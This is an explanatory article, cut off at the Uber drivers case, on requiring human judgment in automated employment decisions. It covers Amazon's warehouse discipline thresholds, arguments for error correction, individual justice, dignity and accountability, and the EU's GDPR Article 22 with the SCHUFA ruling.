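# Requiring human judgment in automated employment decisions

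## Automated employment decisions and the demand for a human

Employers use software for much of the work that managers and personnel departments once did by hand. A program is an automated decision system if it makes an employment decision, or if it produces a score, ranking or recommendation that someone uses in making one. Using such systems to manage workers, from hiring and scheduling to discipline and dismissal, is called algorithmic management. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and parts of the United States have mostly allowed the practice on the condition that a person takes part at some stage, can step in when the outcome is unfair, and answers for the result. People who agree on the wording of this condition can still disagree widely about what an employer has to do to meet it.

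### One worker, from application to dismissal

When someone gets a job in a large warehouse, software may have found her before she applied. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (Carter, 2022) describes programs that search professional networking sites for likely candidates and aim advertisements at them. When her application arrives, a screening program filters out people who miss its criteria and ranks the rest by predicted job performance. Ian Siegel, chief executive of the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, told the Guardian in 2022 that software was reading about three-quarters of the CVs submitted for American jobs. The figure is an estimate from someone whose company is in that business.

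She may then have to play a computer game that turns her behaviour into a profile, or record a video interview. Carter outlines a two-step process that the consumer goods company Unilever and the vendor Pymetrics built. A machine-learning program first compared each candidate's profile with those of Unilever's current employees. The second stage analysed the candidate's language and body movements in a video interview.

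Once she starts work, other programs set her shifts, assign her tasks and measure her output. Employers outside warehouses also use software to manage workers. The insurer MetLife uses it to monitor its staff's conversations with customers and suggest improvements, and a product called Enaible scores remote workers' productivity. Employers can use these measurements to decide pay and assign work.

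The measurements can be very detailed. Gerald Bryson counted stock at Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island, New York, and in 2018 a manager showed him a write-up for 22 errors over three days and thousands of items. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) reports that one of the errors was a count of 19 products in a bin that held 20. Bryson would have been fired for six such lapses within a year. At this stage, a system flags a worker whose numbers have fallen below a target and proposes a penalty. Employers increasingly use algorithms to recommend disciplinary measures, as well as to set shifts and influence pay, according to Aloisi and De Stefano's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026). An employer can also have the system issue the warning or dismissal notice itself.

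### Deciding, recommending and supplying data

A system makes the decision when its output takes effect without anyone doing anything further, such as when it sends a rejection email or closes a worker's account. It recommends when it proposes an outcome that a person still has to adopt. It informs when it supplies data, such as a log of when a worker scanned each parcel, and leaves a person to work out what the data mean and what to do about them.

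Whether a program supplies data, makes a recommendation or makes the decision depends on how the employer uses it. Suppose a recruiter receives 400 applications with a ranking attached and opens only the top 20. The vendor sells the ranking as a recommendation, which it is for those 20 people, but it decided the outcome for the other 380 because nobody opened their applications. Plain data can also amount to a decision. If company policy attaches a fixed penalty to a number and nobody questions the number, the program that produced it has in effect determined the penalty.

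The best-known dispute over where a real system falls concerns an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears complaints of unfair labour practices, about a worker who had lost his job there. Lecher (2019) published the letter's contents in The Verge, in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*. The lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's rate and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". He or she added that the company had dismissed "hundreds" of people at the site for missing productivity quotas between August 2017 and September 2018. An Amazon spokesperson put the number at approximately 300, roughly a tenth of the site's workforce according to CBS News' *Amazon under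 fire for software that recommends firing workers*.

Amazon told The Verge that supervisors could override the process. It went further in a statement quoted in KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, saying it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminated employees. Amazon said the outside lawyer had made a mistake and that the company was trying to correct the record with the labour board.

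The two accounts are closer than they look, because people took part in both. Even in the lawyer's version, as KUOW relays it, managers asked workers each day about unexplained absences from their stations and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. The automatic step came later, once a worker had enough warnings. In Amazon's version, a supervisor could also halt the dismissal. But supervisors did not have to decide on each dismissal, and if they did nothing, the worker was dismissed. How often they used their power to halt dismissals would be better evidence of their role in Baltimore than the power itself.

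The setting may also explain the lawyer's wording. A worker who challenges a dismissal often has to show that a manager acted from a bad motive, which is hard to do when no manager was involved. The lack of human involvement later caused the scandal, but it may have seemed like a good defence at the time.

### The life of a decision system

Automated systems are developed and used in several stages, and people do different things at each. Much of the confusion in such disputes comes from asking whether a human was "in" the decision, as if it happened at one moment.

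| Stage | What happens | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A developer chooses the data, the thing to predict or measure, and the method | Engineers at a vendor or in-house |
| Purchase | The employer picks a product and agrees terms with the vendor | Procurement, personnel and legal staff |
| Configuration | The employer sets thresholds and fixes what follows from each score | Personnel staff, operations managers |
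| Use | The system runs, day after day, on all applicants or workers | Recruiters, line managers |
| Individual decision | One person gets the job, a rejection, a warning or a dismissal | A manager, a personnel officer, or nobody |
| Appeal | The affected person asks somebody to look again | A senior manager or a panel |
| Audit | People examine the results of many decisions together | Internal or outside auditors |

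The employer in this table is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, not the vendor that supplies it. A company like Amazon can be both.

Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), an internal document for managers at the Staten Island warehouse, describes a procedure that includes several of these stages. TOT stands for "time off task", the minutes in which a worker is not doing assigned work. The tool is configured with three numbers. One of them, the "gap time", is set to five minutes, so the tool adds to a worker's total every period away from assigned work that lasts at least five minutes. Each manager runs the tool during the shift to identify the "top offender" on the team, and someone will top the list even when the shift goes well.

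The individual decision begins with a conversation that the guidance calls "seek to understand". The manager asks what happened and may deduct minutes for a real obstacle, such as a fault in the labour tracking. What remains goes against a scale:

- Between 30 and 59 minutes, for the first time in twelve months, brings a first written warning.
- Between 60 and 119 minutes in a day brings a final written warning, and so does a second total of 30 to 59 minutes while the first warning stands.
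- Two hours or more in a day means dismissal. So does a further 30 minutes for someone already on a final warning.

A worker on a final warning who took six unexplained five-minute pauses would therefore reach the threshold for dismissal. If the total reaches the threshold for a final warning or dismissal, the manager must bring in a personnel officer, hold the conversation in an office and have the worker write a statement. The personnel department approves the notice, which is mostly a template with blanks for the date and the minutes. Workers with at least 90 days' service can appeal to the site leader or to a panel on which fellow workers hold the majority, but agency workers cannot appeal.

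This procedure involves more people than the Baltimore letter did, and some of them have real power. A manager who accepts an explanation can bring a total of 35 minutes below 30 and so cancel the warning. But whoever set the gap time at five minutes and the first step on the scale at 30 influenced more outcomes than any manager on the floor, without meeting any of the workers concerned. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Amazon issued 13,000 disciplinary notices at single U.S. warehouse*, Amazon announced in June 2021 that it had begun averaging time off task over a longer period before approaching workers, so the single-day thresholds may no longer apply.

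### What the requirement is, and two ways to read it

The principle is that an employer may use an automated decision system if a person takes part at some stage, can intervene, and answers for the result. These requirements depend on one another, because someone who takes part without the power to change anything can only approve the decision, and holding someone responsible for a result they could not influence makes them a scapegoat. Unlike a ban, the requirements leave automation lawful, which matters when interpreting a measure such as California's SB 947.

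The words "at some stage" make the requirement vague. On a weak reading, any human involvement is enough, including that of the engineer who designed the model or the operations manager who typed a five into the gap-time field. Practically every system passes this test, since people design, buy and configure all of them. On a strong reading, a human must judge the individual applicant's or worker's case and be able to reach a different conclusion from the system's.

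One argument for the weak reading is that some faults are invisible in a single case. Carter recounts how Amazon's recruitment tool for technical staff discriminated against women because it had learned from ten years of hiring decisions in a male-dominated field. A recruiter looking at one CV at a time would have had little chance of noticing this. Someone who examined the training data, or compared results for men and women over a year, could have seen it. People at the early and late stages can also correct thousands of outcomes with one change.

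They cannot consider a worker's explanation that the scanner was broken on Tuesday. That takes a person to review the individual decision or the appeal, which costs money. Properly reviewing the 13,000 notices in Reuters' headline, at fifteen minutes each, would take 3,250 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's full-time work. A company of Amazon's size can afford that. Reading every application to a large employer is a much heavier burden, and employers bought screening software to escape it.

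A legislator need not choose only one. The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano want workers to have an enforceable right to independent human review, which belongs to the strong reading. They also want unions to bargain over the design and introduction of systems, which would involve people from the very start. They insist that the employer stay responsible even when an outside vendor supplied the software.

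### How many employers this concerns

The most recent figures for Europe come from a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick poll for the European Commission, released in October 2026. It covered small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies, but not the largest employers. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% of the firms use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to.

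That headline figure overstates the use of such tools on workers, because it includes any firm with a customer service chatbot. The breakdown by purpose in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) covers only firms that already use the tools. Of those, 36% use them to monitor performance and productivity, and 30% use them for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. These are about 15% and 13% of all the firms polled.

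Surveys of workers give similar figures. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), based on a 2024 survey by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, reports that computer programs monitor the performance of 19% of employees in the EU, allocate tasks to 18% and set the working hours of 10%. A broader question produced a higher figure. In a survey of more than 70,000 workers published by the European Commission (2025), 37% said their employers used AI and other tools to monitor working hours, which could include an electronic time clock.

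About 90% of companies in the Flash Eurobarometer said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated, EUbusiness reports. These answers are self-reported, and they fit either reading of the human requirement. A firm could truthfully say that people decide whether its managers investigate each flagged worker or simply click "approve" every time. The poll's definition of algorithmic management includes tools that only recommend while people take the final decision, and the quality of human review matters most in this large group. Among employers, 49% do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports that 74% of the public supports banning fully automated decisions at work. If the employers' 2% figure is right, such a ban would affect very little of what firms now do.

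### An old rule

The demand for a human is much older than the software that made it urgent. France wrote it into its data protection act of January 1978, the law on information technology, files and liberties. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that assessed a person's conduct on an automated profile of that person's personality. For administrative and private decisions, including an employer's, the profile could not be the *sole* basis, so employers could use one as long as something else also went into the decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

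The European Community adopted the employers' version in its Data Protection Directive of 1995. Article 15 gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, and the first example it listed was "performance at work". One exception allowed a company to automate decisions made when entering into or performing a contract if it granted the person's request or provided suitable safeguards, such as a chance for the person to give their point of view. Under this exception, software could offer someone a job without such safeguards but could reject an applicant only if they were in place.

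Britain's version, in section 12 of the Data Protection Act 1998, left more to the individual. A worker could give the employer written notice in advance not to make such decisions by automated means alone. Without that notice, the employer could do so but had to tell the worker afterwards, and the worker then had 21 days to ask for a reconsideration. The United States had no general federal statute of this kind. In May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive, and the European rule is now in its Article 22.

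## Why the law asks for human judgment

Lawmakers have often required human judgment in automated decisions but have seldom explained what the person is for. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely or given a clear justification for it. An employer that does not know why it needs a person cannot tell whom to appoint, what to show them or how much power to give them.

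Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, also complain that regulators rarely say what they want the human to do. The paper lists nine possible roles. A person may correct the system's output, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or bear responsibility. A person may also serve as proof that somebody has acted, slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help users deal with the system.

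The main reasons for requiring human judgment in employment decisions are that a person can correct errors, treat workers with dignity, give reasons and take responsibility. One person can do several of these things, but they require different skills and powers. Someone who is good at finding faults in scanner logs may be a poor listener and may have no authority to change a policy.

### Catching the system's mistakes

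The simplest reason to involve a person is that software makes mistakes. Someone who reviews the case may notice that a record belongs to another worker, or may know something that nobody entered into the system. If she can also change the outcome, fewer people suffer from the software's mistakes.

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency once used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check. If they did not answer, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93%, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. Even 44% is a terrible error rate, and the gap is not an exact measure of what reviewers contributed, because they may have handled a different mix of cases.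 The state settled a class action by promising to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

Reviewers can also overturn sound decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of the errors but overturns 45 of the 900 sound decisions (just 5%), leaving 105 errors. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of sound decisions that she overturns, review reduces the number of errors only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*. With a 10% error rate, she must correct errors at more than nine times the rate at which she overturns sound decisions, whereas with Michigan's 93% error rate, almost any reviewer would have reduced the number of errors.

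Huq thinks that reviewers usually fail this test. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. In 2018, after pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over had a far lower hit rate. Huq would rather test and repair the system than rely on appeals, because a repair helps everyone and not just the person who appeals. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, calls discretion a "double-edged sword" because it lets advisers use fresh, detailed information about a student but can do harm where good decisions depend mostly on accurate prediction.

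None of this evidence comes from employers, and Huq writes about decisions by the state. Errors may also have different consequences at work. A judge who wrongly releases a defendant may enable a violent crime, whereas a manager who wrongly withdraws a warning loses little. In discipline, it is therefore worth accepting some extra errors of leniency to keep other workers from wrongly losing their jobs and income. This argument is weaker in hiring, where an undeserved second chance for one applicant can take the job from another.

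Under this argument, the reviewer should be a skilled checker who knows where the system tends to fail and has information that did not come from it. The checker doesn't need to meet the worker, or even be human if a second program would catch more errors and overturn fewer sound decisions.

### Judging each case on its own facts

An automated system can treat someone unfairly without making a factual mistake. A system that has learned from past cases, or that applies one threshold to a whole workforce, gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. No list of features covers everything that could matter about a person. Anyone who believes that people deserve to be judged on their own circumstances therefore has a reason to want a person who can consider facts that aren't on the list.

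Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, the ideal of assessing each case on its merits without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. This ideal is separate from consistency and non-discrimination, and may conflict with both. More data would not remove the need for individual justice, because a model with 500 features still sorts people into groups, though smaller ones than a model with five.

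People generalise too, as when a recruiter trusts an applicant because earlier graduates of the same university did well. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a handful of cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If judges decide this way when someone's liberty is at stake, a personnel officer hurrying through a pile of applications probably does too. But a judge who usually relies on a few cues can still stop when a case looks odd, and the same paper defends a power to override a rule when the data are wrong or the case is unusual.

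Huq argues that statistics are good enough for a prediction but are a poor basis for blaming someone for a past act. This distinction matters a good deal at work, though he doubts that it supports a general right. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue right now because it usually is. A friend who has just walked past believes the same because she saw it. Both are probably right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been red. Statistics used to blame someone have the same weakness as the owner's belief, because they would support the same conclusion whether or not the person did the act.

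Huq gives this argument limited weight because the state mostly uses machine learning to make predictions, not to assign blame. Employers make both kinds of decision. A hiring score predicts how someone will perform, while a warning or dismissal for misconduct blames a worker for something she has done. The case for individual judgment is therefore stronger in discipline than in screening. Individual judgment is also more practical in discipline, because employers discipline far fewer people than they screen.

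Individual justice requires a judge with the discretion to set a rule aside even when the system has applied it correctly. A checker who only confirms that the output is right lacks that power. Discretion must also reach the people who need it. In a 2020 talk, *Human judgements in AI loops*, Binns warned against "granting human discretion to the privileged and condemning the powerless to automated decisions". Amazon's Staten Island procedure did something similar when it let established staff appeal to a panel but gave agency workers no appeal.

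### Considering the person

The argument from dignity would hold even if the system were always right:

1. Losing a job, or failing to get one, can change the course of someone's life.
2. To settle such a matter from data alone is to treat a person as an object to be sorted.
3. Only another person can consider someone as a person.
4. So nobody should lose a livelihood unless another person has considered them.

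This way of thinking has had more influence in Europe than in America. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) explores its role in data protection law. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which a human's presence in itself makes a decision more humane, from a weak form, in which the human matters because of what they do, such as hearing the worker's side or letting the worker contest the decision.

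Huq disputes the idea that human attention is dignified. In a system that handles cases in bulk, he argues, someone may have to stand before a powerful stranger who goes through her failings in a few minutes and may dislike her. A machine would review them without forming an opinion of her or telling anyone. He also suspects that people want a human partly out of habit, and that what they now find dehumanising will seem ordinary to their children.

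This objection defeats the strong form of the dignity argument, since a contemptuous supervisor is as human as a kind one. The weak form still holds, because a rushed or hostile hearing would not satisfy it. Workers who would rather deal with the software can also do so if human review takes place only on request. But under the weak form, dignity depends on how a manager behaves in the hearing, which a statute can do little to control.

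The third premise is also open to doubt in hiring, where much of the harm comes from employers not explaining their decisions. Yam and Skorburg (2021), in *From Human Resources to Human Rights*, point out that rejected applicants who cannot learn why they failed cannot plan what to do differently. A clear written explanation would help them, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

This leaves the need for a listener who has time and takes in what the worker says. In the purest version of the argument, the listener doesn't need the power to change the result, because being heard is valuable in itself. Huq cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others which found that people who had a fair hearing from an official were more willing to obey the law afterwards, though later work has challenged this research. That version of the argument may suit employers too well, because a company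 could satisfy it by hearing every worker and changing nothing.

### Someone to answer for the decision

An employer who dismisses someone owes them a reason, which they need to decide whether to accept or contest the dismissal. If the reason is bad, someone should be held responsible. Software cannot be, because it has no money, job or reputation to lose, so a person should be responsible for the decision.

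Crootof and colleagues treat giving reasons and bearing blame as two roles. A personnel officer may explain a decision well without having had any say in it. By their account, a person can legitimately be held responsible if he has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, he only takes blame that belongs to whoever designed or bought the system.

People do seem to care who decides. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered far more whether the data had been collected for that decision or bundled by a third party, so employers who want workers to accept their decisions might do better to look at where the data came from.

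A sceptic can say that the law already holds the employer liable for an unlawful dismissal, whether or not a manager read the file. Huq adds that automated decisions do have human reasons behind them, which designers supplied when they chose the data and what to predict. A manager's explanation, by contrast, may be made up afterwards to fit the score.

These points show that answerability does not require a person in every decision, but not that it can do without a named person altogether. The designer's reasons explain why a company has a 30-minute limit, but not why it should enforce it against a particular worker on a particular day. Liability also depends on proof, and a worker dismissed automatically, as Amazon's lawyer described in Baltimore, has no manager whose motives they can question.

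This argument supports requiring a responsible manager whom the worker can name. That manager can be the operations director who set the limit, even if he has never met her, as long as he has to defend the limit and can change it.

### Thirty-six idle minutes

Suppose a warehouse worker with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, leaves her station four times in a shift for nine minutes each time. The Staten Island guidelines counted every gap of at least five minutes, so her total would be 36 minutes. She would get a first written warning, or be dismissed if she already had a final warning.

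In Amazon's French warehouses, her nine-minute absences would not have counted as idle time, because the idle-time indicator appeared only after more than ten minutes without a scan, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. The software could still have flagged her, since another indicator signalled interruptions of one to ten minutes. SecurityWeek reports that Amazon said it measured idle time to find problems in the supply chain, not to control workers' every movement, and that it would extend the threshold from ten minutes to 30. The French data protection authority had fined the company €32 million over its monitoring. PPC Land reports that France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million in December 2025 and found some of the real-time tracking lawful. How the software classes this worker's absences, and so whether any human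 considers her case, depends first on the thresholds in its settings.

If the software does flag her, the result depends on which kind of human the employer has provided.

| Person | What they ask | What happens to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled checker | Is the record accurate? | It stands, because she really was away for 36 minutes |
| Judge with discretion | Should the rule apply to her? | The judge can cancel it because of her illness |
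| Attentive listener | What happened? | It stands unless the listener can also act |
| Responsible manager | Can I defend this rule and this result? | The manager can withdraw it and change the rule |

The checker does not help the worker because her record contains no factual error. A more thoughtful checker might ask what idle time is meant to measure and conclude that 36 minutes of illness should not count as slacking. But that checker would be judging the worker's situation rather than the accuracy of the data.

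The judge with discretion does best, although Huq has an objection that seems to fit this case well. He argues that when a rule fixes in advance which facts count, a reviewer who hears other facts can do nothing with them. If the policy allows 30 minutes, then 36 is too many. But the law applies as well as the employer's policy. American disability law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, and Fortune (2026) describes a 2022 federal act that imposes the same duty for pregnancy and related conditions on employers with 15 or more workers. Illness therefore already counts under the law, so somebody has to ask about it.

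A shift supervisor can help the worker only after she describes her bowel symptoms, and here Huq's doubts about human attention are hard to answer. The worker might well prefer to give the personnel department a medical note once and have the software leave out her bathroom breaks from then on, without ever explaining herself on the warehouse floor. That is better than a sympathetic conversation every week, and it uses more automation. It still starts with a human decision about what her condition requires and what the job allows.

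Recent lawsuits suggest how that first decision can lose its effect. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Attendance Policy Punishes Disability, Lawsuit Says* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that a dedicated team "reviews each request individually". New Jersey sued the company in October 2025 after an investigation covering a period in which Amazon received more than 27,000 accommodation requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Sued by NJ Over Pregnancy, Disability Discrimination* (2025). The state accuses Amazon of refusing reasonable requests. According to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey Claims Amazon Discriminated Against Pregnant, Disabled Workers* (2025), it also alleges that workers who do get an accommodation often cannot keep up with rigid production quotas and so risk dismissal. Amazon denies having such quotas, and a spokesperson rejected claims that it breaks disability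 law.

If the state is right about the quotas, these workers received individual judgment when a person considered and granted their request, but the target on the floor did not change. The manager responsible for the target is the one who could have prevented this.

### Would consistent rules be fairer?

Many people would instead give the supervisor less discretion. Suppose two workers have the same illness and the same 36 minutes, but the supervisor likes only one of them. With discretion, he can excuse only the worker he likes. A rule that excludes medical breaks treats both the same, regardless of whom he likes.

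Huq's best evidence for this view comes from the criminal courts. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges were no longer bound by the federal sentencing guidelines, which work like an algorithm on paper. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Vendors make a similar case for hiring software. Yam and Skorburg quote a claim that the games sold by Pymetrics remove "biases such as classism, racism, sexism, and ageism" from recruitment.

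Ajunwa (2020) argues in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* that automated hiring can reproduce and amplify bias. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool is a central example. Its engineers built 500 computer models that searched past candidates' résumés for some 50,000 key terms, and the system marked down résumés containing the word "women's" without being told anyone's sex. Yam and Skorburg note that it also picked up verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The tool's consistency was part of the problem, because a biased model can harm everyone who applies rather than only the applicants one recruiter reviews.

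Vendors of hiring software sometimes come close to advertising bias. Ajunwa and Daniel Greene studied 135 documents about hiring platforms from 1990 to 2006 and found that one vendor, Unicru, encouraged its clients to "clone your best people". If most of a company's best-rated people are white men, following that advice will probably lead it to hire more white men.

A deeper problem with the appeal to consistency is that someone has to decide which cases are alike. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that where society is structurally unjust, algorithms left to themselves model this injustice too crudely to be fair. The idle-time tool gives the same total to the worker with Crohn's disease and to a colleague who spent 36 minutes on his phone, which treats like cases alike only if the reason for an absence is irrelevant.

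Ajunwa's answer, however, does little to support human discretion. She attributes much of the bias in hiring to American law's deference to employers, who may reject people for lacking something as vague as "cultural fit". She proposes that if a company fails to audit its hiring system and correct unequal effects, courts should treat that failure as initial evidence that it meant to discriminate.

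The case for consistent rules is therefore strongest in screening, where thousands of people compete on similar information and an unguided recruiter can easily act on prejudice. It is weaker in discipline, where there are fewer cases and the reason for an absence can matter more than its length. Even there, an employer should want to know who benefits from discretion, and it can find out by requiring a written reason for every override and comparing overrides by sex, race and disability. An employer that relies on human discretion needs to monitor how people use it across the whole system.

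## When a decision counts as made by a machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An employer needs a legal ground to let software make such a decision alone. The article does not apply if a person had a real part in the decision or if the effect was small.

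Those limits are hard to determine in practice. Adams-Prassl (2025) reports in *Should we ban automated decisions?* that courts and data protection authorities across the member states contradict one another even on when a decision is "solely" automated.

### Decision, solely, significant

The GDPR does not define "decision". Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", and one of the recital's two examples is "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". Recitals are part of the law's explanatory preamble and are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the law. On this wording, a rejection email, a written warning and a closed driver account can all be decisions, but a scan log is not one until it has some consequence.

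In joint guidelines of 2018, which Adams-Prassl reproduces, the EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely". That reading would make the article useless, since one click by a manager would take any dismissal outside it. Under the guidelines, an employer cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and a person who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The human must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also tell employers to record how far people are involved and at what stage, as part of the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. A dismissed worker's lawyer would do well to ask for that record first.

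The EU Court of Justice used a slightly different formula in La Quadrature du Net, a 2020 case on state surveillance. It held that a measure could not rest "solely and decisively" on the result of automated analysis. The court reasoned that automated analysis of phone and internet data always produces some errors, so officials had to re-examine each positive result themselves before acting against anyone. The case was not decided under Article 22, so it is only a hint that the weight given to the software's output matters as well as the presence of a human.

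A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. A rejected applicant usually had no contract to lose, so her case depends on whether the rejection "similarly significantly affects" her. The 2018 guidelines count decisions that deny someone an employment opportunity as having such an effect, and the recital's recruitment example supports this reading.

Warnings are harder to classify. A first written warning under Amazon's Staten Island procedure cost the worker no money, but it left them closer to dismissal for the next twelve months. It seems right to treat a warning as significant if it counts towards dismissal, but not a message suggesting that someone take a break.

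### When automation is lawful anyway

An employer may make a significant decision by software alone if the decision:

- is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
- is authorised by EU or national law that contains its own safeguards, or
- rests on the person's explicit consent.

Consent is a weak basis at work because someone who fears losing a job cannot refuse freely, so the authorities are sceptical of it. Laws authorising automated decisions mostly concern matters other than employment, and the recital mentions fraud and tax evasion. Most employers therefore have to rely on the contract.

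The authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly. Automation is not necessary if the employer could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method. As an example of when it may be necessary, the authorities' guidelines describe a popular business that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot in practice find suitable candidates without first sifting out irrelevant applications automatically. The guidelines do not set a minimum number of applications.

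An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore requires either that someone takes a real part before the decision, or that the employer has an exception and someone is available afterwards for those who ask. The recital also lists a right to an explanation, which the article does not mention. Lawyers argued for years over whether that right existed, until the Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025) that people can obtain an explanation through Article 15, the GDPR's right of access.

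A further paragraph restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records and trade union membership. Even when an exception applies, an employer may base a solely automated decision on such data only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. Software that dismissed the warehouse worker with Crohn's disease for her sick days would almost certainly be unlawful, however necessary the employer thought it was. It is much less clear that the paragraph would protect her from a tool that counted only her idle minutes, because the tool would have no information about her illness.

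### A prohibition, or a right to object?

Suppose software rejects 900 applicants and nine of them complain. If Article 22 only gives people a right that they must invoke, the employer has to deal with nine cases and the other 891 rejections stand. If it is a prohibition, all 900 rejections were unlawful from the start unless an exception applied.

The wording of the GDPR's article on automated decisions favours reading it as a right that a person must invoke. The article begins "The data subject shall have the right" and sits in the chapter on individual rights, alongside access and erasure. Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 worked in roughly this way, since a worker who wanted to prevent automated decisions had to give notice.

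The structure of the article favours reading it as a prohibition rather than a right to object. One of its exceptions is explicit consent, which an employer would hardly need to obtain if silence were enough. The safeguards would also make little sense under a right to object, because they let people ask for a human in exactly those cases where the main rule does not apply. Such a right would also be of little practical use, because most rejected applicants do not know that software rejected them.

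The 2018 guidelines treated Article 22 as a prohibition. The Court of Justice agreed in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment, describing the article as a prohibition in principle and holding that a breach does not depend on the affected person invoking it. In 2025, Adams-Prassl was still asking whether the article is better understood as an individual right or a general ban. The text reads like a right, so an employer who reads only the text could misunderstand it in good faith.

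### The score that was itself a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the result to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weightings secret. It also argued that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions themselves.

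A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The judges answered that it could, if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

The court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a clerk's involvement might take it outside the article. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but would not have to explain it to OQ, because it had decided nothing. The bank would have to give an explanation but could not, because it did not know the method. Treating the score as a decision puts the duties on SCHUFA, which can fulfil them.

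A vendor that scores job applicants can also make automated decisions itself. Suppose it assesses recorded interviews, scores each candidate from 0 to 100 and sends the scores to an employer that almost never interviews anyone below 60. Because the employer draws strongly on the score, the vendor has made an automated decision about every low-scoring candidate and needs its own exception. The contract exception may apply. It refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", meaning an organisation that determines why and how it uses the data, so the vendor could argue that a future contract with the employer is enough.

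Many vendors have a simpler defence, which is that they handle applicants' data only on the employer's instructions, whereas SCHUFA kept its own files and scored people on its own account. The employer is then the controller for both the score and the rejection, so the gap between two companies that the court's reasoning addressed does not arise. A vendor that builds its own profiles of candidates and sells them to many employers looks much more like SCHUFA.

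"Draws strongly" is also difficult to measure. Suppose a recruiter rejects 97 of the 100 lowest-scoring candidates. She may be following the score, or she may have read each application and come to the same view. The employer could find out by hiding the scores of a random sample of similar candidates. If she still rejects 95 in 100, the score barely influenced her, but if she rejects only 60, it influenced her a great deal. The judgment did not require such a test, and few employers are likely to run one voluntarily.

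The ruling is hard to reconcile with the word "solely". Because the court treated the score itself as the decision, the score could count as a solely automated decision even if a person at the bank took part in the final refusal. Adams-Prassl thinks the judgment has, if anything, added to the confusion, which is a fair criticism of its wording. But the ruling helps applicants, because an employer can no longer assume that involving a person at the end of the process exempts the earlier automated steps from the law.

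### The drivers and the team in Kraków

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what the people in such a process did. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers, most of them British, after its systems picked up signs of fraud. Drivers cannot work for Uber without an account, so this was in effect a dismissal. The drivers denied fraud and complained that Uber would not tell them what they were supposed to have done. They sued in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters there.

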